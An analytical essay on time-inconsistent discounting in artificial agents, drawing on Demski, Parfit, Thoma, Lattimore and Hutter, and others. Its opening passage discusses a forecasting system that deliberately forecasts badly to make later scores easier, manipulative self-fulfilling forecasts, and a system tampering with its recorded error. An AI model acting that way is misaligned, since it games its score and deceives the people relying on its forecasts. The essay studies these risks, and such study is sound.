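Demski sometimes wants a short-sighted agent because a forecaster that values later scores can gain by forecasting badly now. Suppose a system forecasts a shop's sales every day, and the shop orders its stock accordingly. On Monday an honest forecast would score 8, and Tuesday's forecast would then score 5. If the system forecasts too low on Monday, it scores only 7, but the shop runs short of stock, which makes Tuesday's sales easy to predict, and Tuesday's forecast scores 9. A system that values both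 scores equally will forecast too low on Monday, because 7 + 9 is more than 8 + 5, while one that values only its next score will forecast honestly, because 8 is more than 7.

In an earlier essay, *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that supervised learning, in which a network trains on questions with known answers, already tends to produce honest forecasters. Training strengthens or weakens parts of the network according to the score on one question at a time. It therefore weakens parts that make Monday's forecast worse in order to improve Tuesday's score. The gain on Tuesday strengthens whichever parts answered well that day, including parts that did not harm Monday's forecast, so the parts that did harm it gradually lose influence. Demski admits that this may leave the total score lower than it could be and calls it "exactly what we want", since a forecast should fit the world and not the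 other way round. Reinforcement learning differs because it credits earlier actions with later rewards.

The argument is informal and has an exception, since the same parts of a network might happen both to spoil one answer and to gain from that on the next. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, worried that training might produce a system that aims for low recorded error. If capable enough, such a system could tamper with the record instead of answering well. Also, no choice of weights can exclude manipulation through self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a forecast that causes a bank run. Such a forecast earns its score on the same question, so even a system that values only its next score may prefer it. Demski acknowledges this gap.

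The forecasting example gives a good reason to build an agent that values only its next score, but that is not yet a reason to build the agent that chooses between 6 and 10. On Monday, the forecaster gives Tuesday no weight, so it has no reason to control what it will do on Tuesday. The other agent does have such a reason on day 0, when it still prefers the 10. Demski suggests in *Partial Agency* that short-sightedness may be "just a time-preference, nothing special", which seems to describe the forecaster better than the other agent.

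### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Premise 1 is hard to deny. On any one day, the weighted sum assigns every plan a number, so the agent's ranking of plans that day can't be circular. The agent prefers the 10 when asked on day 0 and the 6 when asked on day 1, but these preferences don't contradict each other because it holds them at different times.

How much does this secure? The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who cares equally about every part of his future except future Tuesdays. The man knows that a pain on Tuesday will hurt as much as any other, and that he will be the one in pain. He still chooses a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain in the normal way. His weights are

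$$f_n(i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is a Tuesday and } i > n, \\ 1 & \text{for every other } i \ge n. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the operation brings a reward of −10 if it happens on Tuesday or −1 if it happens on Wednesday. On Monday he values the Tuesday operation at 0 and the Wednesday operation at −1, so he books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he values them at −10 and −1, and would postpone the operation if he could. His weights are time inconsistent because he gives Tuesday's reward a weight of 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and no positive multiplier turns 0 into 1.

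Parfit objects instead to the man's preference on Monday, taken by itself. The man prefers agony to mild pain simply because the agony will fall on a Tuesday, which in Parfit's view is no reason to prefer it.

A variant of the case separates the two faults. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the philosopher Richard Chappell, discusses Sharon Street's distinction between Parfit's man, whose concern changes at midnight, and a man who is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, even on Tuesdays. The second man gives every Tuesday a weight of 0 and every other day a weight of 1, whatever day it is when he decides. These weights never change, so he is time consistent and goes through the operation without wishing he had chosen otherwise, but Chappell still considers him irrational.

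Street had argued that this second man is less strange than he first appears. Someone who stays indifferent to a pain while having it may not really suffer, like a monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Chappell replies, in the terms used here, that Street has changed the reward and not the weight. If Tuesday's pains cause the man no suffering, the reward on Tuesday is close to 0, and he has an ordinary reason to choose Tuesday. To keep the reward at −10, Chappell imagines a machine that will give the man his choice of intense suffering on Tuesday, perhaps after convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as unreasonable as before.

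Another of Parfit's imaginary men is closer to the agent choosing between 6 and 10. He cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because half of 3 is less than 2. Two months later, with both ordeals inside the year, he would prefer the two weeks. Parfit again objects to the line rather than the change of mind. He asks how a pain's being 53 weeks away instead of 52 can be a reason to care half as much about it. He finds concern that falls off gradually with distance at least easier to defend. But in a later interview, Parfit (1995) said that extra distance is no reason to postpone an ordeal, since it won't make the ordeal hurt less.

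The agent's weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 have the same two-step shape, with the line at the end of today instead of the end of the year. A defender of this line can say that the present differs from the future in a way that week 52 doesn't differ from week 53. Still, anyone who finds the line arbitrary is objecting to the weights the agent has on a single day, and that objection applies whether or not the weights change later.

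| Pattern of concern | Time consistent | Draws a line of the kind Parfit objects to |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on future Tuesdays | no | yes |
| No weight on any Tuesday, ever | yes | yes |
| Half weight beyond twelve months | no | yes |
| Hyperbola that restarts each day | no | no |
| Exponential, $c = 0.9$ | yes | no |

Economists mostly focus on the first of these two columns. According to Rizzo and Whitman in *Present Bias and Time Preference*, both neoclassical and behavioural economists accept discounting itself but treat inconsistent discount rates as the warning sign of irrationality. If that were the only test, the man who never cares about Tuesdays would count as rational.

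So premise 1 is true, but it gives the argument little support, because weights can be free of contradiction on every date and still be unreasonable. Followers of David Hume would disagree, because they hold that reason can criticise a desire only if the desire rests on a false belief. For an artificial agent, the question becomes whether the designer had good reasons for choosing the weights.

### Which preferences set the standard

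The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If the agent's day 0 preferences still had authority on day 1, the fact that 6 is more than 5 would not be enough to justify taking the 6.

Parfit sets out a family of views, called the present-aim theory, that support the premise. In the simplest version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. A second version instead uses the desires the person would have at the time of acting if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Under both versions the agent should take the 6, since on day 1 it knows the facts and has reasoned without error. The version Parfit supports adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. Under that version, whether the agent should take the 6 depends on whether the extra weight it gives to today is open to criticism. One can therefore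 accept premise 2 and still reject the conclusion.

According to Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Parfit also objected that views deriving all reasons from present desires cannot account for the authority that a person's future reasons seem to have now. Shemmer finds the objection partly right, since future reasons do sometimes have authority in present deliberation. On day 1 the agent knows that it will value the 10 in full once the reward arrives. Its present weights already count that reward at half its value, but if tomorrow's concern has authority of its own, half may be too little.

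The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a more radical basis for the premise. In *Time-slice rationality*, he argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person at one time and the same person at another is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman divides the view into two claims. Synchronicity is the claim that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. Impartiality is roughly the claim that a person's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

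The four-step argument needs Synchronicity, the claim that an agent that makes no error on any date makes no error at all. Without it, the conclusion about the agent does not follow from premises about single dates.

The usual argument for Synchronicity is that rationality should guide a person from their own perspective. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, compares rules about the past with the advice to buy the winning lottery ticket, which is excellent advice but doesn't help someone who doesn't know which ticket will win. A rule to follow yesterday's plan is similarly unhelpful to someone who has forgotten it. But the agent choosing between 6 and 10 remembers its plan. Doody points out that a rule to follow the plan one *now believes* one made yesterday concerns only a present belief, so it counts as a requirement on a single time. The appeal to perspective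 therefore doesn't exclude this rule. To exclude it, a defender of premise 2 must treat yesterday's preference as having no more authority than a stranger's, which requires Impartiality.

#### Two dates and two people

The comparison with strangers has some appeal. If one person prefers the 10 and another prefers the 6, they are in conflict, but neither is irrational, and the same may be true of one agent on two days. Hanson (2001) makes a related point in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*. The complaint that outsiders can exploit an irrational agent also applies to any group that doesn't act as a single mind, but it doesn't seem to be much of a concern for groups.

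Rizzo and Whitman suggest that discounting a distant future self is arguably no more irrational than discounting a stranger, because the more a person's values change, the less that later self is the same person. This doesn't justify the discounting of the agent with the 6 and the 10. Its concern drops only between today and tomorrow, when it has had the least time to change, and not between tomorrow and next year. The economist Bryan Caplan regards predictably changing one's mind as a strong sign of irrationality. Rizzo and Whitman reply that a reversal can be part of forming one's preferences or of learning that a plan is more burdensome than it seemed. That may well be true of dieters, but the agent had nothing to learn between day 0 and day 1.

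A person can also bind a future self's choices in ways that would be impossible, or at least harder, with a stranger. If an agent could easily do this and had no direct objection to it, surely it would be irrational to leave its later choices free to go against its present wishes. One answer is that people don't want to change a friend's preferences even when they could, and nobody calls them irrational for it. The parallel is imperfect, because the friend already has preferences that the change would go against, and the future self doesn't have any yet.

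If the agent is wrong not to bind itself, it makes that error on day 0. Suppose a device that removes the 6 costs the agent 1 on day 0. By that day's weights, the agent should buy the device, because doing so replaces an outcome worth 3 with one worth 5. If it declines, it makes a mistake by the preferences it has at the time, which is also a mistake under premise 2. This doesn't show that the agent makes a mistake the next day, when it is unbound and the 6 is available. Doody similarly observes that when a person makes two choices in quick succession and could have settled both at once, picking a bad pair is an ordinary error at one time.

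#### Sequences that look foolish

Some critics of Hedden argue that rationality can't be a matter of single times because reasoning takes time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden replies to one of them, Podgorski, that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on single times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes at least one rule for reasoning over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Neither objection seems to apply here. The agent finished its reasoning on both days, and its plan to wait for the 10, which it later dropped, had no missing details.

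More troubling evidence comes from sequences of choices that look foolish even though each choice makes sense when it is made. In Doody's example, somebody pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back. Doody calls this diachronic misfortune, which occurs when a person's actions lead to an outcome that is worse, by the person's own standards, than the outcome of another available sequence.

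Not every such misfortune looks irrational, and Doody uses two game shows to find out why. In the first, one box holds a beach holiday and another holds a skiing holiday. A contestant puts a 50-dollar voucher into one box and then chooses a box to keep. The contestant slightly prefers the beach and puts the voucher there, which is sensible unless a change of mind is more likely than not. The contestant then comes to prefer skiing and takes that box, without the voucher. In the second show, a die determines which box holds which holiday. The contestant puts the voucher in the box that probably holds the favourite, turns out to be wrong, and takes the other box. Both contestants could have had the same holiday and 50 dollars more, but only the first seems to have done something irrational.

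Doody's explanation is that people have come to care about telling flattering and plausible stories about themselves because they depend on cooperation. The first contestant could have hidden the change of heart by keeping the box with the voucher. The second had nothing to gain by pretending, because the audience knew the odds and saw the prizes. If Doody is right, the first contestant failed to satisfy a desire they had at the time, and there is no need for a rule that spans both choices.

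This weakens one objection to Synchronicity but gives it little positive support, and Doody leaves open whether there are requirements across time. The account also doesn't transfer easily to the agent with the 6 and the 10, which has no desire to look reliable. The person with the banana ends up two nickels short by any measure, but it isn't clear that this agent suffers a misfortune. Its outcome is worse by the weights of day 0 (3 instead of 5) but better by the weights of day 1 (6 instead of 5).

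#### Plans and passing preferences

Planning may give yesterday's preferences a claim that a stranger's don't have. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that agents who plan are subject to norms of consistency and of stability over time, which reflect what it takes to govern one's own life. But he rests the force of these norms partly on people's aim of governing themselves over time, which he considers entrenched but not inevitable. Somebody with that aim has a reason to keep to the plan at the moment of temptation, and premise 2 can accommodate that reason. An agent whose whole objective is the weighted sum $V_n$ has no such aim.

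*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, examines the premise most directly. Her example is a person who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break and then get back to work. After the first episode the person prefers to watch a second, and after the second would prefer to have stopped at one. Decision theorists usually assume, often implicitly, that choices should be judged by preferences over outcomes. Thoma argues that the best-known arguments for resisting temptation fail on this assumption.

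In one of them, David Gauthier judges ways of deliberating instead of single acts. People who keep their resolutions seem to do better than people who don't, so keeping a resolution is rational even when it goes against the preference of the moment. But what counts as better depends on which preferences are used. By the preferences someone has after the first episode, the best way of deliberating keeps every resolution except this one. The agent on day 1 could say the same of its plan, since making an exception gets it 6 and following the plan gets it something it values at 5.

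Edward McClennen's argument treats the stages of a person's life as partners who all gain if each does its part. Thoma replies that if the stages are like separate people, the later stage never agreed to anything. If they are one person, she argues, that person has changed their mind about the terms, and it would be odd to hold them to the old ones. She thinks it would be hard to find an account of stages that avoids both problems.

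Thoma suggests giving up the assumption. A preference may misrepresent what a person cares about underneath. If the underlying concern is stable and favours one episode, then stopping after one is rational because it serves that concern. The preference for a second episode soon goes away, which is some evidence for this reading. But the earlier preference isn't always the truer one. Thoma mentions a woman who resolved to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour. Her later preference may be the one that expresses what she cares about.

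This distinction makes premise 2 much safer for an agent defined by its weights than for a human. An economist's weights summarise how a person behaves, and the summary may miss what the person cares about. When a designer specifies the weights, the generalized objective is by stipulation the standard for judging the agent. It may fail to capture what the designer wanted, but that would be the designer's mistake. The agent also never returns to an earlier preference, which could have been evidence that it cares about something its weights miss. $V_n$ covers only the rewards from day $n$ onwards, so after day 2 the agent has no preference between the 6 and the 10.

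### Whether some weights would excuse any conduct

Premise 3 seems to be simple arithmetic, since 6 is more than 5, but it may be too easy to satisfy. If a defender can pick the weights after seeing what an agent did, perhaps every agent does best by some set of weights, and the defence could be used to excuse every agent.

Under Demski's definition as it stands, this is exactly what happens. Suppose that on day $n$ an agent chooses plan A over plan B, and that the rewards $a_i$ and $b_i$ of the two plans differ on at least one of a finite number of remaining dates. Give each date the weight $f_n(i) = a_i - b_i$. Then

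$$V_n(A) - V_n(B) = \sum_{i \ge n} (a_i - b_i)^2 > 0 ,$$

so the weights favour A, whatever A is. An agent that takes 6 on each of three days when it could have had 10 on each has a weight of −4 for every day. Its plan scores −72 and the better plan scores −120, so by these weights it has chosen well.

The trick depends on negative weights. Lattimore and Hutter require that no weight be negative and at least one be positive. Under that restriction, if B gives more than A on every remaining date, then no term $f_n(i)(b_i - a_i)$ is negative and at least one is positive, so $V_n(B)$ must be greater than $V_n(A)$, and an agent that chooses A does not respect its objective. Demski's definition needs the same restriction to rule out any choice at all. The restriction limits a designer little, because the designer can still make an agent avoid an outcome by giving it a negative reward, as with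 the painful operations.

If B gives more on some dates and the same on the others, an agent that gives some dates zero weight can still be indifferent. The forecaster that values only its next score, for example, loses nothing by its own objective when it throws away the score after that. An agent's objective rules out such waste only if it gives every remaining date positive weight.

With more than two options, non-negative weights rule out a little more. Suppose the agent can have 10 on day 1 and nothing on day 2, nothing on day 1 and 10 on day 2, or 4 on each day. Neither of the first two plans beats the third on both days. But for the third to be best, $4(f(1)+f(2))$ must be at least $10f(1)$ and at least $10f(2)$. It must then be at least the average of those two, $5(f(1)+f(2))$, which is impossible unless both weights are zero.

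These limits are still weak. A choice between two plans fits some set of weights whenever the chosen plan is at least as good as the other on at least one date, because all the weight can go on that date. Each decision date also has its own weights, so a choice on one day doesn't restrict the choice on the next. An agent could take the smaller, earlier reward on even days and wait for the larger one on odd days, and all of these choices would be optimal under some generalized objective.

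Premise 3 is not trivial, because the weights must belong to the agent before it acts. A person accused of acting irrationally can't defend the act by saying it would have suited someone with different aims. The rule $\beta = 1/2$, $\delta = 1$ forbids many choices. An agent with this rule errs if it takes 4 today over 10 tomorrow, because the 10 counts as 5. It also errs if it can decide on day 0 and chooses the 6. When a designer has written the rule down, anyone can check the agent's choices against it. The check is harder with people, because weights fitted to a choice can't be used to justify that choice, so they have to come from other choices.

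Even with weights fixed in advance, premise 3 depends on an unstated assumption about what the agent expects itself to do later. The agent with the two-step horizon, which never collected its reward, wrongly assumed at each step that it would stop at the next. Whether it did the best it could depends on whether it should have predicted that it would keep going.

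## Three ways to act on an objective that changes

Even if a designer gives an agent weights for every decision date and wants it to respect them, the agent's best choice today depends on what it will choose tomorrow. The weights alone therefore don't settle what the agent will do. It can deal with this in at least three ways.

Each day, a naive agent finds the best plan by that day's weights and takes the plan's first step, assuming that it will carry out the rest. The next day it plans again. Lattimore and Hutter call this the mixed policy, and say that an agent will follow it if it believes it is time consistent, whether or not it is.

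A sophisticated agent foresees that it will make each later decision using the weights it has at that time. Its strategy, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to reject any plan it would abandon and look for the best among those "that he will actually follow". In effect, it treats itself at each later date as another player with different weights, and works backwards from the last decision.

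A committed agent chooses the plan that is best by its first-day weights and keeps to it, without needing a device that removes its later options. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, call such an agent resolute.

If the weights are time consistent, all three courses are equally good by the weights of every date, as Lattimore and Hutter prove. Otherwise, one course can be better than another by the weights of some date.

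### One set of weights, three results

In the choice between 6 on day 1 and 10 on day 2, the naive agent plans to wait and then takes the 6. The sophisticated agent also takes the 6, but it knew on day 0 that it would. The committed agent waits for the 10. The naive and sophisticated agents behave alike here because neither has anything to decide on day 0.

Suppose the agents also have a third option, a reward of 4 on day 0 that rules out the other two. The naive agent expects to get the 10, which is worth 5 on day 0, so it declines the 4 and ends up with the 6. The sophisticated agent knows that declining would lead to the 6, which is worth 3 on day 0, so it takes the 4. The committed agent declines the 4 and gets the 10. All three use $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$ every day.

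*Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives one definition for both the naive and sophisticated agents, crediting the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In every period the person chooses the best action given their current preferences and their perception of their own future behaviour. The two agents differ only in that perception. The committed agent doesn't fit the definition, because on day 1 it passes up an option worth 6 for one it then values at 5.

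Lattimore and Hutter's example shows how much an agent can lose through a false perception. At the first step, the agent can collect 4 and stop, or collect 1 and move on. If it moves on, it can collect 3 at the second step and stop, or collect 1 there and 3 at the third step. At the first step, the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it gives the remaining two steps weights of 3 and 1.

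| Agent | Rewards it collects | Value by first date's weights | Value by second date's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 |
| Sophisticated | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Committed | 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The naive agent moves on, expecting 9. At the second step it prefers the immediate 3 (9 against 6), so its result is worth 5 by its original weights. The sophisticated agent predicts this and stops at once for 8. The committed agent gets 9, and its result is better than the sophisticated agent's by the weights of both dates.

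### Whether a sophisticated plan exists, and how many there are

Working backwards requires a last decision to start from, and an agent that may live forever has none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one sophisticated plan still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, the rewards are bounded, and the expected value of the remote future shrinks to zero. Game theorists call such a plan a subgame perfect policy. It is a complete rule for acting under which, after any history, the agent of that date could not do better, judged by its own weights, by changing only its own action.

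Their proof sets all rewards after some date to zero and solves the shortened problem backwards. Moving the cut-off later and later gives a sequence of policies, some of which match a single limiting policy for longer and longer stretches. Because distant rewards hardly count, the agent at any given date cannot gain by departing from the limiting policy either.

There may be several subgame perfect policies, however, and their rewards may differ. Lattimore and Hutter find that there are exactly two for the agent with a two-step sliding horizon, which if naive keeps postponing its reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. One is to stop at odd steps and go on at even ones. At an even step, the agent expects to stop at the next step for a slightly larger reward, so it goes on. At an odd step, it expects that if it goes on, it will go on again at the next step and get nothing within its horizon, so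 it stops. The opposite policy, stopping at even steps, works for the same reasons. The agent gets 1/2 under the first policy and 2/3 under the second.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1, which moves first, could pick the policy that yields 2/3. But at step 2 the agent would have an equally good reason to switch to stopping at odd steps, since 3/4 at step 3 is better than 2/3 now. If the agent can pick the policy it likes best at every step, it will again postpone forever. Something other than the weights has to fix the policy permanently. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

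Ties can cause the same trouble in a problem of only three days. In an example from the 2024 version of Skalse and Abate's paper, an agent with hyperbolic weights ($k = 1$) may have to choose between a reward of 1 on day 1 and a reward of 2 on day 2. On day 1 it values both at 1, so it is indifferent. On day 0 it values them at 1/2 and 2/3, so it prefers the later reward. Yet breaking the tie either way counts as sophisticated.

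In another of their examples, no sophisticated policy always does the same thing in the same situation. The agent can take a reward of 1, after which it nearly always faces the same choice again two steps later, or it can set out for a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps and is worth 3.33 now. If it expected to take the small reward every time, doing so would be worth about 3.01, so it would rather set out. If it expected to set out next time, taking the small reward first would be worth about 4.1, so it would rather delay. The agent therefore has to choose at random or let its choice depend on how often it has been in that situation before.

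Lattimore and Hutter prove that in some environments no single list of weights makes an ordinary maximiser act as the sophisticated agent does. Their proof uses a random event to choose between the example in the table and a version in which the reward of 3 at the second step is only 1. In that version the second decision is to wait for the third step (6 against 3), so the sophisticated agent moves on and gets its 9. It therefore moves on when the second-step reward is smaller and stops when that reward is larger. Ties aside, no maximiser with a single list of non-negative weights could do this, because lowering a reward that lies ahead can never make moving on more attractive to it.

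### When foresight helps

Knowing about its own bias can help or harm an agent that favours the present, depending on what the agent has to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this in *Doing It Now or Later*, which studies a person who must do something exactly once. Someone who foresees the bias is less inclined to put off an unpleasant task, but more inclined to take a pleasant thing too early. If the costs are immediate, a small bias can do severe harm only to naive people, who do not foresee it, and if the rewards are immediate, it can do severe harm only to sophisticated people, who do.

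Both effects appear when $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 1$. Suppose the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows by a tenth each day, from 1 on day 0 to 17.4 on day 30, the last day. The naive agent waits until day 29, when taking 15.9 immediately is slightly better than waiting for $0.9 \times 17.4 = 15.7$, so it loses little. The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the reward on day 29. On day 28 it would therefore compare 14.4 with $0.9 \times 15.9 = 14.3$ and take the reward then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the agent takes the 1 on day 0. By the weights of day 0, the naive agent's result would have been worth 14.3.

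Now let the same amounts measure the effort of a chore that the agent must do by day 30. To the naive agent, doing it tomorrow always seems to take slightly less effort than doing it today ($0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$ times as much), so it puts the chore off until day 30, when the effort is 17.4. The sophisticated agent predicts that if it skipped day 0, it would also skip day 1 and do the chore on day 2. On day 0, it counts that later effort as $0.9 \times 1.21 = 1.09$, which is more than the 1 required today, so it does the chore at once.

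In a saving problem, the naive and sophisticated agents can behave identically. Suppose an agent with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$ has 12 units to consume over three days, and its utility each day is the logarithm of what it consumes. The naive agent plans to consume 6, 3, 3, but on day 1 it divides the remaining 6 into 4 and 2. The sophisticated agent foresees that division and still consumes 6 on day 0, so it also ends up with 6, 4, 2. The committed agent keeps to the day 0 plan and consumes 6, 3, 3.

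Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, credit this result to Robert Pollak, who showed in 1968 that with logarithmic utility the two agents save the same whatever the discount function. They extend it to utilities whose marginal value is $c^{-\theta}$, where $\theta = 1$ is the logarithmic case. The sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive one if $\theta$ is above 1 and a smaller share if $\theta$ is below 1. On day 0 of the three-day example, the sophisticated agent saves 58.9 per cent and the naive one 58.6 per cent for $\theta = 2$, while for $\theta = 1/2$ they save 31.0 and 33.3 per cent. The sophisticated agent knows that it will later divide its savings badly by today's standards, so a unit saved is worth less to it. If utility is more curved than in the logarithmic case, the agent saves more to make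 up for this, and if utility is less curved, it saves less. Teaching people about their bias is therefore not a reliable way to make them save more. The result holds as long as the agent consumes the same share of its wealth however rich it is, and it fails when wages are risky or borrowing is limited.

The saving example also shows that one of Strotz's conclusions does not always hold when choices are made day by day. He argued that a consistent planner ends up acting like an exponential discounter whose rate is the one at which the planner's true discount function falls at zero delay. He derived this in continuous time and warned that choices made period by period looked more complex. In the example, consumption falls from 6 to 4 to 2, a drop of a third and then a half, whereas an exponential discounter with logarithmic utility would cut consumption by the same proportion each day.

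### Which agent respects the objective

A generalized objective gives each decision its own weights, so a natural test is whether each decision is the best available by those weights, given what the agent will actually do later.

The naive agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example fails this test at the first step. By its weights at that step, moving on leads to 5, while stopping would have given it 8. Its false belief about what it would do next is a weak excuse, because it knew the rewards and the rule for its later weights, which is enough to predict the second decision. The excuse is better for an agent that is still learning what its weights will be. In the plain choice between 6 and 10, the false forecast does no harm, because the agent has nothing to decide while it holds that forecast. Even a naive agent then does its best by its present preferences, though only because the example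 is so simple.

The committed agent always acts on the weights of day 0, so in effect it has replaced the generalized objective with an ordinary one. Strotz thought it irrational to keep to a plan just because it was once the best. The committed agent's behaviour also depends on when it started. In an example from the 2024 version of Skalse and Abate's paper, an agent with hyperbolic weights can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it starts at that choice, it takes the 2, because the weighted rewards are 2 and 1.5. If it reaches the choice two steps after starting, it waits for the 3, because the rewards weighted from its starting date are 2/3 and 3/4. Two committed agents with the same discount function can thus face the same options on the same day and choose differently, although nothing in the generalized objective justifies treating one starting date as special.

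The sophisticated agent passes the test on every date, so it has the best claim to respecting its objective. But by the weights of every day up to day 29, taking the growing reward on day 0 was worse than what the naive agent did. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* gives a less artificial example, a television viewer who, Thoma stipulates, prefers one episode to none at every moment. If she foresees that one episode will lead to a second, she watches none, simply by maximising on her present preferences with a correct forecast. An agent can therefore respect its objective perfectly and still get a result that it ranks, on every date, below another that its own actions could have produced. Lattimore and Hutter call the sophisticated agent's policy "arguably rational" and say that it isn't always clear that players should follow a subgame perfect policy.

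### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Someone who only watches an agent has a harder task, because the weights and the rewards are both hidden. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually by assuming that the agent discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate ask what can be inferred when the discount function may be any function of delay, in environments that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps.

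In the main example, joining a gym has a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step later is 30. The weights are hyperbolic with $k = 1$. At the start, joining and exercising is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, which is better than going home for 0. After joining, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, which is worse than going home. So the committed agent joins and exercises, the naive agent joins and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never joins. An observer who sees someone never join cannot tell whether that person expects no benefit from exercise or expects to skip it after joining.

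Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows which kind of agent it is watching and the agent's discount function. They also assume that the agent chooses with some randomness, taking an action more often the more valuable it seems, so the observer can learn from the frequencies. A naive agent values an action as if it will then follow the plan that looks best today, while a sophisticated agent takes into account what it will actually do later. If several actions are equally good, the sophisticated agent picks among them with equal probability, which removes the problem of multiple policies. For both kinds of agent, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour reveals only how much the values of the available actions differ in each situation. They leave open exactly what a committed agent's behaviour reveals.

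Many different rewards could produce those differences. Suppose an agent with $\beta = 1/2$ can take 6 now or decline it, and its choices reveal that it values declining at exactly 1 less than taking. Declining might bring 10 tomorrow, which the agent counts as 5, or it might bring 5 today and nothing tomorrow. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but an exponential discounter with $c = 0.9$ should decline the 6 if 10 is coming tomorrow, which it counts as 9, and take the 6 if the alternative is 5 today.

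Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment, even with unlimited data, whenever the two discount functions reduce a reward by different amounts for one step of delay. So a system that has learned a person's rewards from impatient choices cannot, in general, work out what a patient person with the same rewards should do. Their observer does not know at the start which rewards arrive when. An observer who knew that declining the 6 brings nothing today could rule out the 5 and recover the 10, but could not learn that fact from the agent's choices.

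## What the wish to bind future actions shows

On day 0, the agent values the later reward of 10 at 5 and the earlier reward of 6 at 3. If it foresees that it will take the 6, it will give up as much as 2 that day for a device that removes the 6. Demski bases the charge of inconsistency on this kind of wish, in an argument with three steps.

1. The agent would pay now to remove an option that it will have later.
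2. An agent whose preferences are in order never gains by having fewer options.
3. So this agent's preferences are not in order.

Premise 2 sounds like common sense, because anyone who doesn't want an option can leave it alone. As it stands, though, it is false.

### When consistent agents bind themselves

Suppose an agent that weighs all days equally could turn a loan of 10 today into 15 tomorrow, and a lender wants 12 back. Once the agent has the 15, it will do better to keep all of it than to repay and keep 3. The lender foresees this and refuses, so the agent gets nothing. Now suppose the agent can hand over a ring that it values at 20 and will get back only if it repays. It will then repay, so the lender will lend and the agent will gain 3. The agent gains by giving up the option of keeping both the money and the ring, even though its weights are fully consistent.

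The economist Thomas Schelling made such cases famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A promise or threat may be worthless unless the person who makes it can no longer go back on it.

A second exception involves no other person. Suppose the agent would refuse the 6 on day 1, but the effort of refusing is as bad as losing 1. It would then give up as much as 1 to have the 6 out of reach, even though it never changes its mind. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory of temptation on this idea.

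In both cases, removing one option changes what the others bring. If one excludes such cases, premise 2 is true of time-consistent agents. Such an agent has a best plan on day 0, and its later weights will still favour that plan, so it will carry the plan out without any device. Removing an option either leaves the plan available, which gains nothing, or takes it away. (A predictor that acts on what it expects the agent to do falls outside this repaired premise, because removing an option changes the prediction.)

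In the choice between 6 and 10, no one else reacts to which options the agent has, and refusing the 6 takes no effort, so the wish to bind does show that the agent's weights are time inconsistent. But that already follows from the weights themselves. A defender can reply that the agent on day 0 merely wants what anyone might want when someone with different aims is about to decide. To go further, the critic has to show that the wish reveals something worse than a conflict between the agent's preferences on different dates.

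### Reversals without a wish to bind

The naive agent has the same weights as the sophisticated agent but would pay nothing for the device. On day 0 it expects to wait for the 10, so the device seems to remove an option it would not take anyway. If wanting to bind future actions were the test of inconsistency, the naive agent would count as consistent and the sophisticated agent would not, even though they differ only in that the sophisticated agent correctly predicts its own behaviour.

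An agent can even reverse its choices, and have no wish to bind, without being inconsistent at all. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe agents that weigh all dates equally but see distant rewards through noise. The agent forms an unbiased impression $s$ of a reward at delay $t$, and the impression is less reliable the longer the delay. A sensible agent corrects for this by moving its estimate towards $\mu$, the average for rewards of that kind:

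$$\text{estimate} = \mu + D(t)\,(s - \mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}.$$

The hyperbola appears when the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. The constant $\alpha$ is the variance added by each day of delay, divided by the variance of the rewards. The agent treats a distant reward cautiously because it knows little about it, not because it is impatient.

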